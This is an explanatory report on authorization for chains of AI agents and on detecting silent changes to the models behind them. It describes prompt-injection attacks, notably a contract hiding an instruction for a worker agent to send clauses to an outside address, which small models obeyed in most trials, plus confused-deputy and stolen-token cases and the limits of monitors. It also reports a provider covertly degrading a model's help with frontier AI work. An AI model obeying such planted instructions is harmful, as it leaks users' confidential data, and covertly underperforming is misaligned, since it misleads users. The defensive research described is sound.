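They checked three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The table shows what each provides before a developer adds anything.

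| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Scope that can only narrow at each handover | No | No |
| Tokens bound to their holder | No | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | No | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partly |
| Revocation that reaches every enforcement point | No | Partly |
| Complete, tamper-evident log | No | No |
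| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partly |

These ratings rest on different methods. The researchers ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model and saw tool calls outside the agent's task go through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the July 2026 specification. Their MCP ratings also aren't entirely consistent. In a second table, which compares standards, they mark key replacement and revocation as absent and logging as partly covered.

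None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the finding means that developers have to supply their own. A company that puts its own enforcement point in front of its tools could use any of the frameworks safely. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which also found that LangChain and LangGraph don't by default recheck each call a model makes.

The specification's partial protections help only where developers implement them correctly. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw in how they authenticated callers.

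### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues tokens and checks every tool call, to show that existing techniques can meet all eight requirements together. At each handover, the broker creates a narrower, short-lived token bound to the receiving agent. It blocked 11 direct attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a revoked one. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, which was expected because guessing a valid signature is practically impossible. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

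They then measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a sub-agent that had received the orchestrator's token unchanged could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5.

The contrast follows largely from how the researchers set up the two conditions. The unchanged token covered every action, and the broker permitted only the actions in the delegated task, so 1.5 is the average number of actions in the tasks they generated. Larger tasks would have produced a larger number. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on this ratio. They put more weight on the sub-agent's reach not growing under the broker when the company adds tools, but this also follows from the design.

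The experiment therefore confirms that the broker follows its rules. It doesn't test whether a company can describe each task precisely enough to write those rules, or how often a narrow token would stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. The experiment used no language model, and the researchers haven't released the broker's code or connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined. VotalAI sells a product built on the same principles.

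The broker can't stop every confused deputy attack, although the researchers report that it blocks them. They define these attacks as the misuse of authority that an agent legitimately holds. The broker can refuse an action outside the agent's task. But if an attacker persuades an agent that is allowed to pay a claim to send the money to the wrong account, and the token doesn't specify the account, the broker will approve the payment. This is consistent with the researchers' own security goal, which requires only that a hijacked agent stay within its delegated authority.

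They also found that a stolen token still works for an attacker who can present the victim's identity. The broker relies on other software to establish which agent is calling, so token binding is only as strong as that software.

### DelegateGuard: permission for a purpose

A token for claim 4417 lets an agent read the record but doesn't limit what the agent may then do with the contents. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes permissions that also limit this later use. Each permission specifies its holder, its purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A program outside the model checks every tool call, message, memory entry and new delegation against the permission.

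For a child permission derived from a parent, the rules are:

purpose(child) lies within purpose(parent)

labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)

operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)

destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)

depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Depth is the number of further delegations allowed, so every chain eventually ends. An action also fails if anyone has revoked the permission or one of its ancestors.

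In the researchers' example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send certain clauses to an outside web address. The worker's permission only lets it transform the text and send it to the user, so the monitor refuses the outside address but still delivers the summary.

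Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, followed such instructions in 42 and 44 of 45 attacks, respectively. The monitor blocked every resulting action. Any correct implementation would have done the same, because each attack used a destination or a delegation that the permission didn't include. Larger current models might follow fewer of the instructions, but the monitor would block the same actions from any model.

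In a harder test, Qwen2.5-7B had conversations of several turns and could revise its plan after a refusal. The monitor reduced leaks of secret data from 38 of 45 attacked workflows to 9, and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks with it in place. The remaining nine leaks were all in code review, where the worker had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent leaks to a permitted place that outsiders can see, such as the insurer's dashboard. As with local views, this is because a monitor that ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends can't distinguish a secret from a harmless comment.

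Reliable labels could distinguish the two cases. In the design, the software that retrieves data attaches the labels, and agents can't remove them. But in the tests against a determined attacker, the monitor relied on labels that the agent declared for its own data, so a compromised agent could leave them out. For the medical restriction to hold, the insurer would need label tracking like that in FIDES.

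Across 450 runs of complete workflows, DelegateGuard reduced the leak rate from 73% to 20%, but so did a much simpler per-agent guardrail, a fixed list of permitted destinations. The researchers also built ten cases to show the difference between the two. In five, a worker sent data after somebody had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The fixed list let all ten through, but DelegateGuard blocked them.

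The purpose field seems to add less than its name suggests, because each agent states the purpose of its own actions and a compromised agent can state a false one. False purposes gained attackers nothing in the tests, since the limits on data, operations and destinations still applied.

The initial permission matters more, because the monitor enforces whatever permission trusted software creates from the user's task. With a single outside address added for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Several other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to send anything, blocked all the harmless work instead, which developers would notice quickly.

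### NIST's search for common practice

Companies have no standard way to combine these techniques. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and designs with their eight requirements and found that none met them all. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply identity standards to agents, in a draft concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. The project is intended to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

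The paper mostly raises questions, including how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf. The project would begin with agents inside an organisation, such as office assistants and coding agents, and would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. It would cover the insurer's own fleet but not an unknown agent that the partner sends to collect data.

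The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026). The note still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a hub for further material. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the original paper used "AI".) The centre now accepts comments with no deadline.

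*Back to the Future* drew on the same comments, and NIST followed it in October with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The practice guide has yet to appear. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The concept paper had listed these among the guidance the project would apply. Companies can therefore follow official advice on individual tokens, but there is not yet a tested official design for passing authority through a chain of agents.

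### Permitted actions that add up

Suppose the insurer lets its agents pay for repairs of up to $2,000 each but requires a manager to approve anything larger. A storm damages a house, and the repairs come to $9,000. An orchestrator divides the claim into roof, gutters, windows, ceilings and carpets, and gives each part to a different sub-agent. Each sub-agent receives permission to make one payment of up to $2,000 on this claim, and each pays $1,800.

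Every token is narrow, short-lived and bound to its holder, and the delegation records are complete. No sub-agent has more authority than the orchestrator had. Yet the insurer has paid $9,000 on one claim without the manager's approval. Nobody tried to evade the limit; dividing a large repair by trade is a sensible way to organise the work.

Attenuation can't prevent this because it compares each child's scope with its parent's, one child at a time. A $2,000 limit on each child doesn't cap the total, since five children can pay $10,000 and fifty can pay $100,000. DelegateGuard's check doesn't help either, because none of its conditions depends on what other agents have already done. A similar problem arises when an orchestrator divides a spending budget among sub-agents.

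Surapani and colleagues call the missing control "aggregation bounds". They propose seven requirements for authorising agents' actions, and name aggregation bounds and enforcement while agents are running as the main unresolved gaps. They also explain that even a perfect delegation record isn't enough, because it shows who passed authority to whom, and tracking aggregation requires a separate record of where information came from and where it went.

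For payments, the insurer could keep one running total per claim and have the payment system check it before every transfer. This fleet-level control is fairly simple because somebody has already decided which total matters. Controlling how much data an agent reads is harder. An agent that receives a separate, properly approved token for each of 300 claims a day will have read most of a small town's medical records within months. Nobody approved that collection, which may reveal things that no single record does.

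Booth and colleagues raise this problem in the concept paper, asking how an organisation can determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user is allowed to see the combined answer. A limit on the number of records per agent would be easy to enforce, but the insurer could exceed it by starting more agents. A limit on records per town would catch the collection, but it might also stop the claims department from working after a storm, when hundreds of people in the same town file claims in a week.

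## What goes wrong when the model behind some agents changes without notice?

A narrow credential limits which records the summary agent can open, but not how it describes them. The description depends mostly on the model, which the insurer rents from a provider. The model can change while the agent's instructions, tools and guardrails stay the same, and nothing alerts the other agents in the chain.

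### The summary agent gets a better model

For months, the summary agent has counted physiotherapy as part of the preceding operation. A typical summary in shared memory reads "Wrist surgery, $18,000." In mid-April, the provider moves the agent's alias to a new release, and a similar claim produces "Wrist surgery, $15,000; physiotherapy, $3,000." Both summaries are correct, and most people would prefer the second.

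The analysis agent groups costs by the name of the treatment. It reports an average of $18,000 for wrist surgery in March, $16,500 in April and $15,000 in May. The April average is halfway between the other two because half of that month's summaries come from each release. No hospital has changed its prices, but the averages look like a steady fall in the price of surgery, so the partner lowers its forecast.

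The insurer's checks pass every summary because each one is acceptable by itself. Someone can only notice the error by comparing summaries from before and after the change, or by knowing the analysis agent's undocumented assumption that "surgery" includes physiotherapy.

More cautious wording can do similar damage. Where the old release wrote "$18,000", the new one might write "about $18,000, final invoice pending". A claims handler would find the new wording more useful, but if the calculation tool accepts only plain numbers, the analysis agent may leave the claim out. Claims with pending invoices are often the complicated, expensive ones.

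A stricter per-agent check would have prevented most of this. The insurer could accept the summary agent's output only as a form with separate fields for surgery, physiotherapy and outstanding invoices. The form wouldn't help if the new release filled in every field properly but made different judgements, such as about which accidents count as sports injuries.

### Four ways the model can change

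| Cause | Example at the insurer | Warning the insurer might get |
|---|---|---|
| The provider moves an alias | The summary agent's alias points to a new release | An email or a changelog entry |
| The provider changes how it serves a pinned model | A faulty server setting degrades the intake agent's messages | Often none until the provider explains |
| The provider retires a pinned model | The reporting agent's model stops answering | An announcement weeks or months ahead |
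| A different model answers | A safety check declines a medical record, and another model summarises it | The model's name in the response |

The model behind an alias can change often. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). The paper examines how much providers disclose, and defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed.

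The researchers used public documentation and ordinary access to the models to answer 29 questions about each of nine companies that sell access to their own models. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The average company earned 44% of the available points.

| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
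| Publishes a changelog | 8 |
| Documents a name that stays fixed to one release | 5 |
| Documents changes in behaviour for each version | 3 (the paper's text gives 4) |
| Publishes which release each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its notes | 2 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model answering them is the one in its safety report | 0 |

The scorecard measures disclosure, so the insurer can't use it to find out how often silent updates happen. But the results suggest that reading changelogs is not enough, because most changelogs cover new releases and prices better than changes to existing models.

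Models with the same name can also behave differently on different hosting services. Abraham and Bucknall checked seven hosts and found that only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model, a setting that can affect the answers. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't. So two agents with identical configurations could behave differently if their departments buy access from different hosts.

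### Gains and losses behind one average

An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed that commercial GPT models behave differently from one dated version to the next. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured the differences question by question for the newer GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 500 test items on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on following precise instructions. Each model answered all 900 items 50 times, and requests to different models differed only in the model name.

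The repetition matters because a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the model labels at random, the same method found practically no changes.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
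|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade improved results on some items and worsened them on others, even when the average rose. A company that looked only at the averages would have welcomed GPT-5.5, although it did reliably worse than its predecessor on one instruction in twelve.

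After the move to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score on the instruction test fell by 3.9 points under the official strict scoring, which checks each answer exactly as the model wrote it. Under the official loose scoring, which first removes some differences in surface formatting, it fell by only 0.04 points. Almost all of the decline was therefore in exact compliance with the required format.

Whether that counts as a decline depends on who or what reads the answer. A claims handler would hardly notice the change, but the insurer's calculation tool parses answers strictly, so the same change could leave the analysis agent with missing claims. The new model also used 36% more tokens per request on the instruction test, so changing models can raise the bill.

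These rates are probably higher than a company would find in routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong. They also compared models that customers select by name. An alias can introduce similar differences on a day the customer didn't choose.

### Faults behind an unchanged name

Pinning a version protects against a moved alias, but not against faults in the provider's servers. Three such faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The model names stayed the same throughout.

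The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 mistakenly went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the company's coding agent go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others had none.

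A second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The third fault, in the software that prepares models for Google's chips, could drop the most probable next token.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The insurer would have had an even harder time because it can't inspect the provider's servers.

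The software between the model and the agent can change too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in quality in March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products, including the company's toolkit for building agents. Direct access to the models was unaffected. One change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug caused the clearing to repeat on every later turn, so agents continued without a record of why they had chosen their earlier steps.

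In another change, Anthropic instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. The company's account concerns coding quality, but Wang and colleagues found that agents limited to 25-word summaries dropped rules about data far more often than facts. A provider's word limit could therefore also weaken a control that relies on agents repeating a rule.

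Providers sometimes alter a model's behaviour on purpose without telling the user. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 had hidden safeguards against helping to develop frontier language models. The safeguards made the model less effective at such work, for example by modifying the prompt, instead of switching to another model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage that software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The company later told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. An insurer's claims work would not have triggered them.

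### When the old model stops answering

A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits (recorded code changes) that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of 22,555 commits, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned a model that had already shut down.

Two people labelled a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. After correcting for this, Kim estimated that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. Across all matched commits for retired models, the median date was 39 days after shutdown.

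The labels don't fully support the abstract's description of these late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail. Of the genuine late migrations, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% just tidied up lists of models. So although four in five of all genuine migrations were late, only about a third were repairs made after the old model had gone.

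Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only 13% of migrations were late. Leaving that service required rewriting code, not just changing a model name, which may also have encouraged people to plan. The data covers open-source projects, some no longer in use, so a large insurer might do better.

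Some failures produced no visible error. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the program caught the error from the missing model and returned something else, such as an apology or an empty result. One program that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the summary agent's software handled the error by writing "No treatment costs recorded", the analysis agent would treat the outage as a series of low-cost claims.

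When a model is retired, its users also have to switch to a different one, with the gains and losses that Xu and Wu measured. Projects whose code included tools or agents needed a median of 63 added lines to migrate, compared with 6 for projects that only sent prompts.

### When another model answers instead

Anthropic's newest models run with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can have declined requests sent automatically to another model. One classifier category covers biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods, but useful life sciences work can trigger it too. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company keeps a safety margin in which the classifier blocks content that is very likely harmless, although an update has made such blocks much rarer.

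The roofer's broken wrist is unlikely to set off the classifier, but a claim from a laboratory technician who caught an infection at work might. If the insurer had switched on fallback, another model would summarise that claim, and later requests in the same conversation could go straight to that model for about an hour. The choice of model would then depend on the subject of the claim, so the cost trend for infections could come partly from a different model than the trend for fractures.

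When a fallback model answers, the response includes the name of that model. But the summary agent writes only the summary to shared memory, so the analysis agent can't tell which model produced each summary unless the insurer's software stores the name with it. The "restricted" classification was lost in the same way when the summary agent wrote about the roofer.

Without fallback, a declined request can return a normal response that has no text but includes a code giving the reason. An agent whose software ignores the code could store a blank summary. Companies can also set up fallback themselves, for instance to a cheaper model when a budget runs low.

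### Notes that outlive the model

After a model is replaced, shared memory may still contain thousands of its summaries. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested how well one model can use what another has stored. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from its training.

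Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into free-text notes and into records with fixed fields. Both models then answered questions from both sets.

| Type of memory | Model answering | Correct with Llama's memory | Correct with Qwen's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-text notes | Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
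| Fixed fields | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Goyal and Ray measure the effect of the swap by comparing each model's score on inherited notes with its score on its own notes. Llama gained 9.9 points with Qwen's notes, and Qwen lost 13.3 with Llama's. These differences may simply reflect that Qwen wrote better notes, since both models did better with them. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 65% for Llama's.

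An operator would more likely compare results with those from the day before the upgrade. Switching from Llama to Qwen while keeping the old notes lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen was much better at answering from the full history (91% against 71%). The reverse switch made almost no difference.

When the memory had fixed fields, it hardly mattered which model had written it. This supports giving the summary agent a form to fill in, but the researchers had designed the fields to fit the histories, and real claims contain facts that no form has a field for. The two models also come from different companies, so they might differ more than successive releases of one model would.

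Rewriting damaged notes without the original history never raised accuracy to 90% of what the new model reached with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, while Llama reached it in none because it hit its output limit. The insurer would therefore have a reason to keep the source material for each summary, which conflicts with the aim of storing less medical data.

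An upgrade can also leave the search system partly out of date. Many agents find stored text with an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers so that similar texts can be matched. Goyal and Ray replaced an embedding model with a newer version, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after they reconverted all the stored text. When they reconverted only half, accuracy rose by 5.0 points, and no error message showed that the other half was still unconverted.

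### Two percent at each of four steps

Suppose all four of the insurer's agents use the same alias, and a new release changes how each agent handles 2% of claims. If the changes are independent, the share of claims affected somewhere in the chain is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴ = 1 − 0.922 ≈ 7.8%

The 2% is only an illustration, and an affected claim isn't necessarily wrong. A later agent may ignore the difference or correct it.

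The changes probably won't be independent, because a claim with unusual wording may be difficult for the same model at every step. The total share of claims affected is 2% if the same claims are affected each time and 8% if no claim is affected twice, so assuming independence gives a total close to the worst case.

A model change does more damage when it affects both an agent and the agent that checks its work, because the checker may miss errors that the new release introduced.

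A checking agent's standards can also shift when its model changes. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive model releases the same instructions for grading how well a passage answered a search query, then compared the grades with those of human assessors. The regression rate was 28.0% for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and 2.3% for the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

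The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, although the paper describes it as a share of the older model's correct grades. Agreement with the human assessors fell by at least 20 points, from between 56% and 60% to between 36% and 39%. Losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered it by no more than 17 points. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades that the older model had got right. With different, more detailed instructions, the same upgrade improved agreement.

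Yu and colleagues also used a model to sort the errors that newer Gemini Flash releases had introduced. With the detailed instructions, a third of the errors were slightly relevant passages graded as completely irrelevant. A checking agent that became stricter in this way would start rejecting summaries it used to accept, and the insurer might wrongly blame the summary agent. These tests involved single judges, and no published study appears to have followed a model change through a whole chain of agents.

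### Which harms need several agents?

A company with only one agent could suffer most of these problems.

| Harm | Could it happen with one agent? | What more agents add |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers get worse | Yes | Later agents build on them |
| The model stops answering | Yes | A default value can pass down the chain as if it were data |
| Another model answers some requests | Yes | The model's name may not reach the next agent |
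| A new model makes poor use of old notes | Yes, if the agent has a memory | One agent's notes affect every agent that reads them |
| The output no longer suits its recipient | Yes, if an ordinary program reads it | An agent may misread it and carry on, where a program would often stop |
| Small changes build up over several steps | Yes, if the agent calls the model several times | Different teams may own the steps |
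| An agent and its checker fail on the same items | No | |
| Agents with the same job start to treat people differently | No | |

The last of these can happen even if the new release is better than the old one. Suppose an insurer runs ten customer service agents, five on a pinned version and five on an alias. After the alias moves to the new release, the five agents using it start asking for a doctor's letter before they confirm that a policy covers physiotherapy. The insurer would accept either practice if all ten agents followed it. But two customers with the same policy now get different answers depending on which agent they reach, and testing any one agent alone would not reveal the difference.

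## How can an operator detect and manage model changes across a fleet?

Testing one agent can seldom reveal a small decline in its model, but combining the results of many agents that share the model can. Suppose the insurer's agents pass 95% of their test cases and a new release lowers the rate to 92%. Each agent has six test cases and passes all of them 74% of the time with the old release and 61% with the new one, so a perfect score is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

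### How many test runs does it take?

A standard formula gives the number of runs each release needs to reveal a fall in the pass rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 95% to 92%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 runs per release. If all 200 agents use the same model, running six test cases on each agent gives 1,200 runs in total. The insurer would expect about 60 failures before the change and 96 after it.

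This calculation assumes that all the agents switched to the same release, that the change affects their tests about equally, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If an agent's six results have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,200 runs provide only as much information as 600 independent ones. If only a quarter of the agents get worse, each by three points, the fleet's average falls by 0.75 points, which would take more than 14,000 runs to detect.

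An average can also stay level while some tasks improve and others get worse, as Xu and Wu found. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) therefore recommend a separate threshold for each type of risk. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every structured output correctly and commit no security violations. They tried the approach by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed stable from model to model, while structured output changed more.

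Setting a separate threshold for each category leaves fewer runs behind each result. If each of the insurer's agents has one test case in each of six categories, a category has 200 runs per release, enough to detect a fall in the pass rate from 95% to about 87%. Requiring a perfect score is too strict, because a model that gets the format right 99% of the time would fail a 100-case test 63% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

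*RADE* (2026) suggests a simpler statistic, the share of requests for which two versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. Somebody should inspect these requests, although a difference isn't necessarily bad. The statistic would catch a customer service agent that began asking for a doctor's letter, but not the summary agent's new way of listing physiotherapy, because that agent still produces a summary each time. *RADE* therefore pairs the statistic with a check on correctness.

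### A swapped model and a drifting one

Tests can show that performance has declined without showing why. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) distinguish substitution from drift within one named model. In a substitution, the customer asks for one model and gets another, perhaps a cheaper one. In drift, the provider changes the model's weights, instructions, safety filters or servers but still regards it as the same model. Methods designed to tell models apart can miss drift because they often average out variation within a model.

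The paper treats a model name as a reference, *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s*, where *i* is the name, *c* the circumstances of a request (such as its time, region and account) and *s* the complete system that answers it. The reference is stable if *s* stays the same in all the circumstances that matter. Otherwise, a test result may be correct for the system tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system in use now. If the insurer's auditor approved the summary agent in March, the approval might not apply in June, even if the model name is the same.

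Ristea and Mavroudis studied how stable model names are by analysing system_fingerprint, a field that OpenAI describes as identifying the server configuration behind a response. They collected 69,600 responses to a fixed prompt between March and May 2026, using six model names, four of them dated. The responses for each name contained between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses.

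The dated names therefore didn't each correspond to one fixed configuration. This doesn't show that the answers changed, because the researchers analysed the fingerprints, not the answers, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint field means. An insurer that raised an alarm at every new fingerprint would get constant alarms. The field was useful for finding out which version an alias pointed to, since gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version and none with the other two dated versions. But OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

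### Tracking token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates.
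2. Repeat the request several times to create a reference set, and do the same later to create a second set. The tests used ten responses in each.
3. Average each candidate's log probability within each set, then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the responses between the sets many times and recalculate the difference. If shuffling rarely produces one as large as the original, the model or its servers have probably changed.

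The request has to be repeated because the probabilities it returns vary slightly from one moment to the next. One letter is usually enough because most modifications affect all of a model's weights, and so shift its response to almost any input.

The researchers tested the log-probability method on 290 copies of five small open models, which they had modified by further training, deleting weights or adding random noise. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means it perfectly separates changed models from unchanged ones. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, which isn't clearly worse given the margins of error. But at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $332 with the algebra questions and $0.14 with log probabilities.

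They then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those OpenAI endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, later returned 129 different fingerprints in Ristea and Mavroudis's data. The two studies' periods don't overlap, but the comparison suggests that many fingerprint changes barely affect the output. But the alarm threshold was very high, at 12 standard deviations above the recent average, so the monitoring may have missed smaller changes.

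The main obstacle to detecting model changes from log probabilities is that most endpoints don't return them. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% of working endpoints did. Checking the first token's probabilities could also miss a change that only makes answers shorter, since those probabilities could stay the same.

### Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

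*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that detects model changes using only the model's output. It relies on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At the lowest temperature, the model should always pick the most probable token. But if two tokens are almost tied, rounding and small differences between servers can make the same input sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which one token appears every time.

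To find such inputs, the software sends many short random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of the inputs it kept 50 times as a reference. A routine check takes 15 requests, three for each of five inputs. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a tied input becomes more and more sensitive to small changes, while an input with a clear winner becomes useless for detecting them.

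On modified copies of nine open models, B3IT scored 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best output-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, one of the hosts, confirmed one of these in its changelog, which said it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

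The researchers found suitable inputs on as many as 78% of 131 endpoints. They had chosen inexpensive endpoints, so the share could differ for the models a company would use for difficult work. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the model generated was not visible.

### Fingerprints of tool choices

An agent's choice of tools can also identify its model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, give a model an ordinary task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three different email services. Models have consistent preferences among such tools. The researchers use 20 tasks with 50 attempts each, shuffle the order of the tools every time, and record how often the model picks each one. The fingerprint φ is the list of these shares, and the distance between a suspect model and a trusted reference is:

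*T* = ‖φ(reference) − φ(suspect)‖²

As with log probabilities, shuffling the results between the two models shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself. It was also less sensitive than other methods to hidden instructions that a host adds to a request. In 15 tests where only these instructions changed, AgentProv wrongly reported a different model once, while a method that compares text did so ten times. A full check takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar, which is cheap enough to run weekly but not hourly.

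The method needs a trusted reference, either a copy of an open model the company runs itself or the developer's official service. The insurer could also save its own fingerprint each month and compare it with the next month's. But the published tests mainly compared different models, so they don't show how well this would detect drift.

### What outside tests can't establish

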